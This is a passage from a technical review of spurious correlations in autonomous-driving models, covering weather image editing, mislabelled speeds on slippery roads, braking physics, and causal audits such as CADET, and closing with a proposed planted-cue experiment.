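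Alavi's experiments give clearer evidence about edits. Training on edits to some false cues did not teach the network to ignore the rest. The first experiments used bird photos with two false cues, the background and a watermark, and swapped each one exactly. Editing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photos where only the watermark was misleading, and editing the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% where only the background was. Accuracy in the worst group still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background edit, 85.8% with the watermark edit, and 98.2% with both. In a harder test with eight false cues, editing four of them cut accuracy by 42.4 points in groups where only the other cues were misleading.

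Last Layer Ensemble, Li and colleagues' own remedy, avoids the problem by dealing with every known cue at once. One shared network feeds several output layers, each trained on a different kind of edit, and another layer estimates which output layer suits the image. A driving version might have separate layers for edited weather, time and location, but the researchers would still have to know which cues to edit.

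### Naming the cues nobody suspects

Confounders can be hard to anticipate. Few engineers would have suspected watermarks, but covering every test photo with one lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns that removing known false cues can lead a model to rely more on unknown ones, and that tests built around the known cues won't reveal this.

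Alavi tried to automate the search for confounders. A vision-language model describes images that the network gets wrong and images that it gets right with confidence. A language model uses the differences to list possible confounders, and software edits each one to see whether the network's output changes. The search correctly identified the background and the second object in Li and colleagues' car images. With exact edits for both, accuracy in the worst group rose from 20.0% to 94.1%.

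Rendering, the second requirement from the start of this section, was the weaker part. With edits from a generative model, the same score reached only 72.0%. On the bird and car images, only 14–43% of the generated edits that passed an automatic check had changed the type of background. Better generators should help with rendering.

Mistakes that get past the check are especially harmful while other false cues remain. Alavi deliberately replaced the bird but kept the old label in 5% of the bird photos with an edited background and an untouched watermark, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The equivalent in driving would be an edit that erases the car ahead.

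Wang and colleagues varied some factors without rendering them. Their model uses features that represent pictures and words in the same form, so they could replace the features of a tree in the camera image with those of the word "house". A language model suggested the replacements. Performance improved by 5.5% on average and by 14.4% in the city in rain, but fell by up to 5.1% on country roads at night. Darkness was one of the things they replaced, and they attribute the errors to how little was visible in those scenes. A person or a model still has to name each factor before this method can vary it.

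### Weather between the categories

Even a named factor can vary in ways that its listed classes miss. Most lists divide weather into classes such as "dry", "rain" and "fog". *CaRS*, presented at the computer-vision conference WACV 2026, argues that these classes leave out changing weather. A shift from sun to rain, for example, can abruptly alter the light and distort the outlines of objects.

The objection matters for false cues too. Suppose the recorded rain in the braking example was mostly drizzle, while the editor added only downpours. The edited copies would show plenty of heavy rain without a close car, but drizzle would still come with a close car 80% of the time, so the model could keep braking for drizzle.

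The CaRS dataset contains 16 transitions. Five kinds of weather (sunny, cloudy, rainy, snowy and foggy) form ten pairs, and the researchers used eight of them in both directions, leaving out sunny–cloudy and sunny–snowy. A variational autoencoder turns two pictures of a street into short codes z_i and z_j. It then rebuilds images from mixtures of the two:

z = αz_i + (1 − α)z_j

Moving α between 0 and 1 in ten steps changes the simulated weather gradually. For each scene, the CaRS network makes a prediction at every step and averages the scores. This averaging is a form of backdoor adjustment with the stage of the weather as the confounder, so CaRS combines simulated changes with a correction inside the model.

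Moving in a straight line between the codes for a sunny image and a rainy one represents changing weather in a rather limited way. It makes the raindrops and puddles fade together, but when a real shower ends, the rain stops at once and the road stays wet. Low sun on a wet road can also make it harder to see than either sunshine or rain, so visibility doesn't always fall between the two.

The results also fall short of the idea. When the researchers trained the network on all the transitions, it scored between 89.6 and 95.3 out of 100 for overlap (Dice) in finding the road, a little better than its rivals in every transition. When they trained it only on cloudy-to-rainy scenes, it scored 65 on rainy-to-cloudy ones. Those contain the same two kinds of weather in the opposite order, so unfamiliar weather can't explain the drop. The network may have learned particular streets, since the researchers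 used just 293 images of each kind of weather and split the dataset at random. On real driving images from BDD100K, it scored 58, which is poor for telling road from everything else, though *CaRS* presents it as evidence of robustness.

CaRS makes a good case for varying the strength of simulated weather continuously, which a fog formula or CARLA's sliders already allow. It provides little evidence on whether this improves driving, because it includes no planner tests.

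### Real data, pretrained features and more sensors

The competing approach is to put less effort into simulating named factors and more into giving the model better information about the road, through varied recordings, pretrained features and several kinds of sensor.

Varied recordings can improve a model's performance in conditions they don't contain. Mallak and Maalouf's best model scored 60.6% in the city on a dry day after training only on country roads by day. Adding country roads at night raised this to 70.1%, but lowered the score in the city in rain from 80.7% to 78.7%. Recording the missing condition was more reliable. Adding dry city driving as well raised the score in the city in rain to 93.1%, while the score on the original country roads fell only slightly, from 100% to 98.9%.

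Adding more recordings of one condition helped less than Mallak and Maalouf suggest. They report a gain of 11.8 points from using 14 recorded drives instead of 5, but the 5 drives took place in spring and the 14 in summer. When both sets were summer drives, the gain was 4.8 points.

Real data have to contain the rare combinations, which become scarce quickly as false cues are added. With two false cues as strong as rain, a close car with neither appears in 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2% of frames. With five, a close car with none of them appears in 0.016%. That would be about three seconds of nuScenes, which has about five and a half hours of driving, or 32,000 miles out of 200 million. A company with a large fleet could find those frames and give them more weight in training, which would require it to name the factors but not to render them.

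Pretrained features made the largest difference in Mallak and Maalouf's tests. The first two networks in the table learned from driving images alone. The others added a small driving network to a large vision model that stayed unchanged.

| Model | Average score in unfamiliar conditions | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40.4% | about 7 ms |
| Vision transformer | 57.2% | 17 ms |
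| Transformer with DINO features | 84.0% | about 40 ms |
| Transformer with CLIP features | 86.4% | about 67 ms |
| Transformer with BLIP-2 features | 88.5% | 2,355 ms |

The slowest of these is currently unusable on the road, because a car at 50 km/h would travel 33 metres between decisions. DINO features give most of the benefit at a practical speed. *See Less, Drive Better* (2026) reports a similar gain under nearly the same conditions. In the city at night, a model without pretrained features scored 0.45 out of 1, while three models with them scored between 0.78 and 0.87. The best of the three used randomly selected image patches instead of the whole image.

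On a snowy country road, Wang and colleagues' model scored 0.14 without pretrained features and 0.96 with them, though neither version had driven in snow during training. On a real car at a test track in summer, the version without them crashed 7.3 times per kilometre while following the lane, and the version with them didn't crash. No weather generator described so far has results like these from a real car. The comparison is a little unfair to simulation, because the vision models had probably been trained on plenty of internet photos of snow.

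But pretraining doesn't remove false cues from driving data. If rain predicts braking in the recordings, features that make rain easier to recognise could strengthen the model's tendency to brake when it rains. Pretrained models also rely on false cues of their own. Li and colleagues found that CLIP still used watermarks to recognise cartons, and that pretraining on billions of Instagram images nearly doubled one model's reliance on the background.

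Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) argues for more sensors. Waymo says lidar measures the shape of the scene, cameras read signs and traffic lights, and radar tracks speed through rain, fog or dust that blocks a camera's view. Detailed maps help when visibility is poor. Waymo also prefers a few large models trained on vast datasets, so that the data, rather than engineers' assumptions, determine what is relevant.

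Waymo's account of its own design doesn't include a test of the same system with and without each sensor. The company gathers driving experience in real winters but also simulates tens of billions of miles, so it doesn't treat real data as a substitute for simulation.

The braking example gives a better reason to consider extra sensors. A more accurate estimate of the car ahead can make every false cue matter less, including those nobody has identified. The estimate must be right more than 80% of the time to outweigh one false cue as strong as rain, more than 94% for two that point the same way, and more than 98.5% for three. Radar might provide that accuracy in fog, whereas edited camera images can only train the model on poor views.

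But a new sensor can introduce a new false cue. Amini and colleagues tried an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. Most of those changes come from the car's own movement, so a model can infer the driver's steering from them instead of from the road. On a real test track, a model trained by imitation needed 28 interventions. Training on simulated viewpoints with corrected steering lowered the number to 18. The researchers then broke the link between the car's motion and the right steering by varying the motion, not the weather. They had the simulated car move randomly before each training example, and the number fell to 6.5.

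## When bad weather should change the driving

Training on images edited to show different weather, with the original labels copied over, teaches a driving model to act the same way in all weather. This is appropriate for recognising cars, since the label "car" stays correct when snow is added. But a speed label of 90 km/h recorded on a clear, dry road may be wrong once the image shows snow or fog, because tyres grip snow less than dry asphalt and drivers can't see as far in fog.

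### Braking on a slippery road

A car that brakes as hard as the road allows stops within the distance

d = v² / (2μg)

v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), and μ is the friction coefficient, the largest braking force the tyres can produce as a share of the car's weight. *Design of Lightweight Driver-Assistance System for Safe Driving in Electric Vehicles* gives μ as close to 0.7 in normal weather and 0.4 on a wet road. Tian, Li and colleagues (2021) measured about 0.5 in rain, 0.2 on snow and 0.1 on ice in *A simulation based large bus side slip and rollover threshold study*. The table applies the formula to a car at 25 m/s (90 km/h).

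| Road | μ | Braking distance | Speed left after 46 m of braking | Speed at which the car could stop in 46 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.7 | 46 m | 0 km/h | 90 km/h |
| Wet | 0.4 | 80 m | 59 km/h | 68 km/h |
| Snow | 0.2 | 159 m | 76 km/h | 48 km/h |
| Ice | 0.1 | 319 m | 83 km/h | 34 km/h |

The dry figure agrees with the Queensland Government's *Stopping distances on wet and dry roads*, which gives 45 metres for an average family car, plus 38 metres travelled before the driver reacts.

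Friction varies a lot even within one kind of weather. In *Comparison of standardised roughness measurement methods and friction potential tests*, Müller and Müller analysed 2,080 emergency braking tests around Berlin and found friction values from 0.66 to 1.05 on dry asphalt alone. Liikenneturva's *Stopping distance*, a Finnish road-safety calculator, is based on better grip than the table, and its figures imply braking distances of 35 metres on a dry road, 52 on a wet one and 104 on snow. Snow at least triples the distance in both the table and the calculator.

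### What a copied speed teaches

Suppose a driver on a dry road comes round a bend at 90 km/h, sees a stationary queue and brakes fully, stopping just behind it after 46 metres. An editor then adds snow to the frames and keeps the labels. A model trained on the edited frames would start braking at the same point on real snow and hit the queue at 76 km/h.

Most copied labels do less harm, because drivers rarely brake at the limit. A gentle stop from 90 km/h, at 1.5 m/s², takes 208 metres and is still possible on snow, where the tyres allow almost 2 m/s². A wet road also matters less at low speed, adding only about 4 metres to a 5-metre braking distance at 30 km/h. The faulty labels may therefore go unnoticed in everyday driving and cause trouble only in an emergency or on a fast bend.

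Edited copies can also cancel out what a model would have learned from real snow. Suppose the recordings contain 900 dry frames at 25 m/s and 100 snowy frames at 17.5 m/s, because the drivers sensibly slowed down. Engineers copy every frame into the opposite weather and keep the speeds. The average speed is then 24.25 m/s in both dry and snowy frames, so a model with no other clue to the right speed would drive almost 7 m/s faster on snow than the people did. An editing trace would help in this case, because the model could learn that unedited snow goes with low speeds.

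Backdoor adjustment doesn't have this fault, at least in principle. In the example of the two recording campaigns, rain had no effect on braking. Suppose instead that in the city, experts brake in 50% of wet frames and 40% of dry ones, and in the suburbs, they brake in 15% of wet frames and 10% of dry ones. As before, 80% of the wet frames and 20% of the dry ones come from the city.

| Calculation | Braking on wet roads | Braking on dry roads | Difference |
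|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 43% | 16% | 27 points |
| Backdoor adjustment for the campaign | 32.5% | 25% | 7.5 points |
| Edited copies with the original labels | 29.5% | 29.5% | 0 points |

Adjusting for the campaign removes the 19.5 points that come from where the engineers recorded and keeps the 7.5 points that come from the rain, whereas copying the labels removes both. This difference favours Tang and colleagues' general approach over weather editing, but CausalVAD has no campaign labels, so it may not separate the two effects either.

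### How much people slow down

The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) has collected measurements of how weather affects traffic. FHWA's *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?* lists these reductions in average speed:

| Road and conditions | Reduction in speed |
|---|---|
| Freeway, light rain or snow | 3–13% |
| Freeway, heavy rain | 3–16% |
| Freeway, heavy snow | 5–40% |
| Freeway, low visibility | 10–12% |
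| Main road with traffic lights, wet | 10–25% |
| Main road with traffic lights, snow or slush | 30–40% |

*Intelligent Transportation Systems* reports that traffic in a rural area slowed by 5.5–7.0 km/h in rain and 9.0–13.7 km/h in snow. Light rain may make little difference, since FHWA's *Empirical Studies on Traffic Flow in Inclement Weather* cites research in which wet roads did not slow drivers until the rain reduced visibility. A speed copied from the original clear-weather drive is therefore a reasonable label for simulated drizzle but a poor one for a simulated snowstorm.

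Road capacity, the largest number of vehicles that can pass in an hour, gives an indirect measure of following distance. When it falls, the average time between vehicles on a full road rises. In the FHWA figures, capacity falls by 10–30% in heavy rain, which corresponds to 11–43% more time between vehicles, and by 12–27% in heavy snow, which corresponds to 14–37% more. The gap in metres grows by less, because the traffic is also slower.

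Labels recorded in real bad weather aren't perfect either. With the friction values in the first table, a driver would have to slow by 24% on a wet road and 47% on snow to keep the same braking distance as on a dry road. Freeway drivers slow by less than that, and the longer gaps they leave make up for only part of the difference. A model that imitated them faithfully would also have a smaller safety margin than on a dry road.

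### When slowing down is not enough

Waymo says in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that its software can tell snow, slush, ice and normal road surface apart, and that it adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip. Waymo trained the system on tens of thousands of miles of real snowy driving, in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. It also uses closed courses to teach the cars to handle a loss of traction on ice, and simulation to practise winter driving all year. The account contains no test results, but a planner that treated snow and dry asphalt alike couldn't make the adjustments Waymo describes.

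A recall six months later involved weather that required a different action. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, an empty Waymo car reached an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The car detected that the water might be impassable but drove on at reduced speed. That day, Waymo restricted its service at times and places with a higher risk of such floods, and it later recalled the software in 3,791 vehicles. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

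The filing gives no cause for the fault, and nothing in it connects the fault to simulated weather or copied labels. It does show that slowing down isn't always the right correction, since the car had already slowed down and needed to stop.

### Rain with dry-road labels

*CLAP* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a recent example of copied labels. Its method helps an existing driving model handle difficult places, such as construction zones, without retraining it. Each place gets its own tuned "soft prompt", a list of numbers that the model receives along with the camera images. Connected cars would download the prompt as they approached.

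Each place has only 5–20 difficult training frames, perhaps all from sunny afternoons, so a prompt trained on them might fail there in the rain. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues used Qwen-Image-Edit to make rainy and dusk versions of the frames and kept the recorded paths as labels. They argue that the paths remain valid because the editor preserves the road layout and traffic positions.

That argument covers where the car should go but not how fast. Each label consists of eight future positions, half a second apart, so the distance between them also sets the speed. The editing instruction for rain specifies a wet road, puddles and reduced visibility, all of which are reasons to slow down. The labels are more likely to remain correct for dusk, which doesn't make the road slippery.

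The table gives the average distance error over four seconds, in metres, for a driving model called ReCogDrive:

| Method | Difficult frames, original | Difficult frames, edited | Normal frames, original | Normal frames, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive alone | 2.125 | 2.284 | 1.007 | 1.154 |
| With CLAP, no edited training images | 1.426 | 1.877 | 0.934 | 1.178 |
| With CLAP and edited training images | 1.408 | 1.291 | 0.928 | 1.072 |

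When CLAP was trained without edited images, its error on difficult frames rose by 32% once the test images were edited to show rain or dusk. Adding edited images to the training data cut the error on the edited test frames by 31%, to below the error on the original frames. The same editor produced the edited training and test images, so some of this gain may come from familiarity with its style.

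The results show that the plans became less sensitive to a change in appearance. They can't show that the plans suit a wet road, because the test compares each plan with what a driver did before the editor added the rain. Suppose the driver went straight on at 10 m/s, and a planner chose the same path at 9 m/s because of the rain. The planned position would fall behind the driver's by a metre every second, for an average error of 2.25 metres over the eight positions. People slow down by at least that much on wet main roads, yet this planner would score worse than both versions of CLAP on the difficult edited frames. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that performance in other weather remains an open question and needs real-world testing.

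### Getting a better label

The easiest remedy is to use edited images only for perception. Engineers can use the detection and mapping errors on an edited frame and ignore the planning error. They could also keep the shape of the path as a label and discard its timing, because snow affects the safe speed more than the direction of the lane.

If engineers leave the planning labels out of the simulated weather data, the planner learns how to respond to weather only from the original recordings. If those recordings link rain with braking because of rush hour, the false link remains. Copying the original planning labels to the simulated versions removes that link, but it also removes the real reason to brake in rain.

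Another remedy is to have an expert drive the scene again in a simulator, which produces a new label instead of reusing the original. The simulated road must then be as slippery as it looks, and CARLA's wet roads are not. CARLA's documentation page *1st. World and client* states that weather changes "do not affect physics", so an expert driving through CARLA's standard rain would have a reason to slow down for poor visibility but not for poor grip.

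Engineers can lower the grip themselves. CARLA's *How to control vehicle physics* explains how to set tyre friction separately for each wheel. Its example uses values from 1.0 to 4.5, far above most real coefficients, so engineers need to calibrate the setting against the car's behaviour.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this calibration in *VLM-CASE* and showed how much grip matters. They added a snow texture to CARLA's roads and lowered the friction to 0.2, compared with 0.8 for dry roads and 0.4 for wet ones. In their system, a vision-language model identifies the road surface, weather and lighting every two seconds. A table converts its outputs into estimates of grip and visibility, which limit how hard the car may brake or turn and how closely it may follow.

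On snow with no car ahead, two controllers that assumed dry-road grip finished only 6 of 18 runs each. They left the lane at every speed except the lowest on each map. The controller that accounted for the snow finished all 18, at an average of 44 km/h, compared with 59 km/h on dry roads. In another test, where a car ahead braked hard to a stop, a controller that adjusted only for grip finished every run on snow, and one that adjusted only for visibility finished every run on a wet road at night.

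A controller like this could serve as the expert and label thousands of simulated drives. But it has learned only to keep its lane and follow another car, and Yang and colleagues still have to check the friction values on real roads. Simulating new drives also means either giving up the original video or rebuilding each recorded scene so that a slower car can move through it. Using a game engine brings back the problem of unrealistic images.

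Engineers can keep their recordings and relabel the speeds, leaving the path unchanged but spacing the future positions more closely. For example, they can slow the car from 90 to 48 km/h on snow to keep its braking distance the same. This needs no new driving, but someone has to choose the friction, because a generated picture of snow has no real road surface on which to measure it. Engineers can instead base the speeds on human traffic, but the slowdown varies widely, from 5% to 40% on freeways in heavy snow.

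Relabelling also makes the label inconsistent with the video. The other cars still move at dry-road speeds, and the later frames show the view from a car that didn't slow down. A model that compares consecutive frames would detect a speed of 90 km/h while the label gave 48 km/h. Lowering the speed in the label also isn't enough for a flooded road, where the car has to stop or take another route.

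A planner can choose its speed without imitating recorded speeds. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes CLAP-AD (unrelated to CLAP), which scores a set of possible speeds and can follow a requested speed by choosing the closest option it rates as safe. On Bench2Drive-Speed, a closed-loop test of driving quality and of how closely a planner follows requested speeds, it raised VAD's driving score from 40.23 to 90.52. SparseDriveV2, a more cautious planner, drove better (94.63 against 88.47 for the CLAP-AD version in that comparison) but followed the requested speeds much less closely (51.13 against 82.53). A system that recognised snow could set a lower requested speed for a planner like CLAP-AD, but it would still need a good estimate of the road's grip.

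## How to tell whether a model has dropped a false cue

A model can score better in rain and still be using rain as a cue. In the braking example, where a close car is ahead in 80% of rain frames, the model that brakes whenever it rains scores 80% on ordinary recordings, while the one that follows the camera cue scores 75%. Its weakness appears only in data where the link between rain and close cars is reversed.

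Engineers rarely have recordings in which the link is reversed, so researchers have looked for ways to use existing data to measure what a model relies on.

### Removing one object at a time

*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audits a trained planner without retraining it. An unrelated 2024 method for predicting trajectories has the same name. The audit works on planners that, like VAD, represent each road user as a query.

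1. The software removes one object by replacing its query with a blank or average one.
2. It measures how far the planned path moves. Dividing this by the largest change that any object in the scene causes gives the object's influence I, from 0 to 1.
3. It estimates whether the object could physically affect the car.
4. It flags objects that have a large influence but could hardly matter.

The physical estimate is

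ρ = c × max(π, τ) × ω

Here c is the detector's confidence that the object exists, and π is how far the object's current and predicted positions overlap the car's path. The urgency τ rises as the time to a collision shrinks, and ω gives extra weight to vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. The audit score is then

PCR = I × (1 − ρ) × (1 + λσ)

σ measures how much the object's influence varies between environments, such as sun and rain, and λ sets the weight of that term. If ρ is 0.6 or more, the audit sets the score to zero, so it never flags an object that could plausibly matter. It flags objects that score above 0.5.

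Guo and colleagues tested the audit on SpurGen, a set of 400 artificial scenes with a simple made-up planner. They programmed the planner to brake for real hazards, but also for mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards in sunshine. Mailboxes had an average influence of 0.84 and an average ρ of 0.06, which gives a score of about 0.79 without the σ term. Vehicles in or entering the car's path had nearly as much influence, 0.76, but their ρ of 0.78 kept their score low.

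The table compares the audit with simpler rules. Precision is the share of flagged objects that were false cues, recall is the share of false cues that the rule found, and F1 combines the two.

| Rule for flagging an object | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a large influence on the plan | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| It could not physically matter | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Its influence varies between environments | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
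| CADET score | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The audit works well on SpurGen because most of the false cues are objects beside the road, which count as irrelevant under the physical estimate. A false cue inside the car's lane would be harder to find.

### A false cue that never varies

The rule based on variation failed because it assumes that a true cause affects the plan in the same way in all conditions, while a false cue affects it only in some. This assumption can fail in other tests too. The billboards fit it, but the planner braked for mailboxes in sun, rain and darkness, so the rule missed them. The rule also flagged real hazards as false cues, because the planner was sensibly more cautious about pedestrians at night and about vehicles cutting in during rain.

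Guo and colleagues argue that training data alone can't show that a correlation is spurious if it holds in every environment. If drivers in all the recordings brake near mailboxes, a mailbox predicts braking as reliably as a true cause does. Ruling out the mailbox requires information from outside the data, and CADET uses the physics of moving objects for this. Pearl similarly argues that statistics can't detect confounding without a prior judgment about what causes what.

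### Tests that a repair passes by construction

The audit can also repair a planner by masking the flagged objects while the planner drives. One way to test the repair is to delete all the physically irrelevant objects and check that the plan stays the same, but Guo and colleagues warn that this test can be meaningless. A repair that masks every object with a low ρ gets a perfect stability score of 1.00, because the test then deletes objects that the repair has already removed.

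They therefore added a new irrelevant object to each scene and ran the audit and repair again. The stability score was 0.822 without a repair, 0.969 with CADET and 0.993 with the rule that masks everything physically irrelevant. That rule still scored highest, but it masked 67% of all objects, compared with 13% for CADET. A stability score therefore needs a second measure, such as whether the planner still reacts when the car ahead brakes. CausalVAD's noise tests had a similar weakness, since a planner that ignored other cars would have passed them.

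### What the audit found in a real planner

Guo and colleagues audited SparseDrive on 81 frames from nuScenes, with 4,016 detected road users and other objects. On average, removing a physically relevant object changed the plan about 9.5 times as much as removing an irrelevant one (0.046 against 0.005). But removing the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan by 0.048 on average, about as much as removing a typical relevant object.

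They take this as evidence that the planner occasionally relies heavily on false cues. But they compare the largest of roughly 40 values in each frame with an average, which exaggerates the problem. Blanking a query also gives the planner an input that may never have appeared in training, and this could cause some of the change.

Masking the flagged objects raised the average open-loop distance error from 0.89 to 0.96 metres and the collision rate from 0% to 0.08%. Guo and colleagues conclude that distance error, which depends mostly on the car's own speed, does not reflect changes in what the planner relies on. They may be right, but the masking may also have changed very little. Stability rose only from 0.887 to 0.896, and it was measured with the flawed deletion test because nobody has labelled the irrelevant objects in real frames.

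The researchers also cleared the planner's memory before each frame. This made the measurements independent but prevented the audit from detecting a planner that copies its earlier actions.

### Can an audit of objects find reliance on weather?

CADET is poorly suited to finding reliance on weather. A planner has a query for each car but none for the rain, which affects the whole image. If the planner brakes in rain on an empty road, the audit has no object to remove. If rain makes the planner brake too hard for a distant car ahead, the car is physically relevant, so the audit sets the car's score to zero.

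The σ term compares influence across weather, but the SpurGen results did not use it, because it needs repeated measurements of the same object in different conditions. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that the audit can miss a shortcut spread thinly across many queries, which is how a weather cue would probably appear.

Rain is sometimes a good reason to slow down, so an audit can't use physics to rule it out as it would a mailbox. It can only use physics to estimate how large the response should be. The audit could re-render a frame as wet or snowy, leave the traffic unchanged, and compare the change in planned speed with the change that grip and visibility justify. In the earlier calculation, a car would have to slow from 90 to 68 km/h on a wet road to keep its braking distance. A planner that slowed to 30 km/h on the same clear, wet road would be suspect. So would one that did not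 slow down at all, although it would get a perfect score on CADET's own consistency test, which measures whether the plan stays the same after a change such as day to night.

### Estimating the effect of rain from recordings

Another kind of audit needs no edited images. Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, presented at WACV 2026, estimate how each condition in which a picture was taken affects a network's performance. They begin with a graph of those conditions. Low light, for example, leads a camera to use a longer exposure and a higher sensitivity setting, and all three affect the image. For a condition V, the quantity they want is

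ACE = E[M | do(V = new value)] − E[M | do(V = old value)]

M is a measure of performance, such as whether the answer was correct, and E is an average. The graph shows which other conditions to hold constant. A second, simpler model learns to predict M from the recorded conditions. The researchers then use it to predict M for every image, once with V at the old value and once at the new one, and average the differences. This method applies backdoor adjustment to testing instead of training.

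The researchers checked the estimates on data for which they could calculate the true effects. They drew ten random graphs, each linking five kinds of image damage such as blur, noise and low contrast, and applied the damage to 50,000 photographs per graph. They then set each kind of damage by hand and measured its true effect on three image classifiers. The estimates were off by less than 1 percentage point on average, compared with a typical true effect of about 5 points. Leaving four arrows out of the graph added less than half a point to the average error.

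The tests also showed that the effect of one condition can depend on which others are present. One type of noise lowered the accuracy of ResNet50, a common classifier, by 29.1 points when the images had no other damage, but by 7.0 and 12.4 points in two of the simulated settings that did. Similarly, the effect of simulated rain on otherwise perfect images could be a poor guide to the effect of rain at night through a dirty lens.

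Drenkow and colleagues did not test driving models. To show whether a driving model uses rain as a cue, their measure would need M to be the model's action, such as whether it brakes, instead of its accuracy. The effect of rain on accuracy shows only whether rain makes the model worse.

The braking example shows what the adjustment would add. A model that follows only the camera cue brakes in 65% of rain frames (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25) and 35% of clear ones. The raw difference of 30 points looks like reliance on rain, although the model ignores the weather. In both kinds of weather, it brakes in 75% of frames with a close car and 25% of the rest, so the adjusted effect is zero. For the model that brakes whenever it rains, the adjusted effect is 100 points.

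The calculation requires a record of the weather and the traffic in every frame. Drenkow and colleagues had to use simulated data because public image collections lack enough information about how the pictures were taken. Driving data may be more suitable because nuScenes has boxes around road users and researchers have already separated its rain frames. But the small errors come from tests in which the researchers had recorded every relevant condition. They tested the effect of wrong arrows in the causal graph but not of an unrecorded confounder.

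### Simulated weather in the test

Many tests of driving in bad weather also use simulated weather. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) added fog, snow and rain to the nuScenes validation frames by blending in noise or a layer of simulated weather and adjusting brightness and contrast. It compared seven driving systems, four of which appear here, at three levels of severity.

| System | Distance error: clean | Snow | Fog | Rain | Collisions: clean | Snow | Fog | Rain |
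|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 m | 1.05 m | 0.81 m | 0.91 m | 0.13% | 0.69% | 0.56% | 0.59% |
| VAD | 0.72 m | 1.11 m | 0.75 m | 0.81 m | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.30% | 0.53% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 m | 1.10 m | 1.08 m | 1.09 m | 0.58% | 0.58% | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| RoboDriveVLM | 0.39 m | 0.42 m | 0.41 m | 0.41 m | 0.14% | 0.17% | 0.17% | 0.18% |

RoboDriveVLM, the researchers' own system, combines cameras with lidar and radar, and its performance barely dropped. The researchers damaged the lidar data by removing, shifting and adding points, so the system's advantage depends partly on how realistic that damage was. OpenEMMA's collision rate also hardly changed, but only because it was already high on clean images.

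VAD's collision rate quadrupled in artificial snow, but it had barely changed in Li and colleagues' earlier artificial-snow test. The snow may have looked different, or the planner may have relied less on its cameras in the earlier test, where it also received the car's speed. Without a comparison with real snow, neither result shows what VAD would do in a real snowstorm.

The problem is worse when the same software makes both the training and test images. Suppose every edited frame carries a detectable trace, so the model learns to brake for untouched rain but not for edited rain.

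Engineers then edit their test recordings in the same way, which reverses the link between rain and close cars. The model detects the traces of editing, applies its rule for edited frames and is right 80% of the time. It appears to have dropped the false cue, and it scores higher than a model that does follow the camera cue. On real recordings with the link reversed, it would be right only 20% of the time. This is the driving version of the test Guo and colleagues warn about, because the repair and the test depend on the same tool.

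### Studies that come close

A convincing test would plant a false cue of known strength in the training data, apply different remedies, and have each model drive with the cue reversed. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) came closest to this. In one of its CARLA tasks, traffic was heavy by day and light at night during training, and the test broke this pattern. Scores were scaled so that a standard model got 1.00 under the training conditions. In the changed conditions it scored 0.56, and six other methods scored between 0.47 and 0.55.

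The researchers' own method scored 0.99. It randomly picks one value in the description of a situation, such as the brightness, and replaces it with a very different value from an otherwise similar situation. Because the choice is random, nobody has to name the confounder. A learned model then predicts what would happen next and how good the result would be, instead of copying the old outcome.

Those are two advantages over weather editing, but the test was also much easier than driving from cameras. The models received a short list of numbers in which brightness was already separate from traffic. They also learned from rewards instead of imitating an expert. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested the method only on simple inputs like these, and that swapping values sometimes breaks true causal links as well as false ones.

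In *AutoFocus-IL*, Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) used imitation learning from camera images. They took the CARLA demonstrations that Banayeeanzade and colleagues had recorded with an eye tracker and drew icons on each frame to show the driver's actions, including a red circle for braking. Their method uses a vision-language model to identify the objects that matter and penalises strong features elsewhere in the image. On unfamiliar routes, it scored 30.2 out of 100 without the icons and 26.8 with them. All the methods tested used the same basic network, which made the comparison fairer than most. But the remedies all acted on the model's features, and the experiment included neither weather edits nor a reversed cue.

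In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested a reversed cue on a robot arm. They paired one camera position with one instruction and a second position with another. When they gave the second instruction from the first position, the robot carried out the first instruction. They report that carefully chosen changes to the training data reduced such shortcuts in simulation and on a real robot.

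*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) provides the best template for this test in driving, a benchmark of 100 paired routes. Each pair keeps the place and traffic the same and changes one thing, such as adding a traffic cone in the next lane, where it should make no difference. Across seven models, the share of routes completed successfully fell by an average of 22.8% on the changed routes. The success rate of a rule-based driver with access to exact positions fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, so the changed routes were not simply harder to drive. However, the benchmark tests existing models and does not plant a cue in their training data.

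### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have compared image changes, feature corrections and motion remedies on the same planted weather cue. CARLA would suit a first comparison because its rain does not make the road slippery, so an expert that reads exact positions from the simulator would drive the same way in rain and sunshine. Researchers could record these drives and select them so that a close car is ahead in 80% of rain frames and 20% of clear ones. A second set with no such link would show how much worse the model drives simply because rain blocks its view.

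Testers should also plant a second cue, such as a billboard that usually appears before a stop, and not tell the people who apply the remedies. Otherwise weather editing would have an unfair advantage, since its users would know what to edit. Testers could then use paired routes like those in Fail2Drive to check for false cues that nobody planted.

The same driving model would go through each kind of training:

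1. plain imitation, and imitation with the rare combinations repeated
2. weather changes made by the game engine, and the same changes made by a generative model
3. a feature correction like CausalVAD's, and the same network with random prototypes
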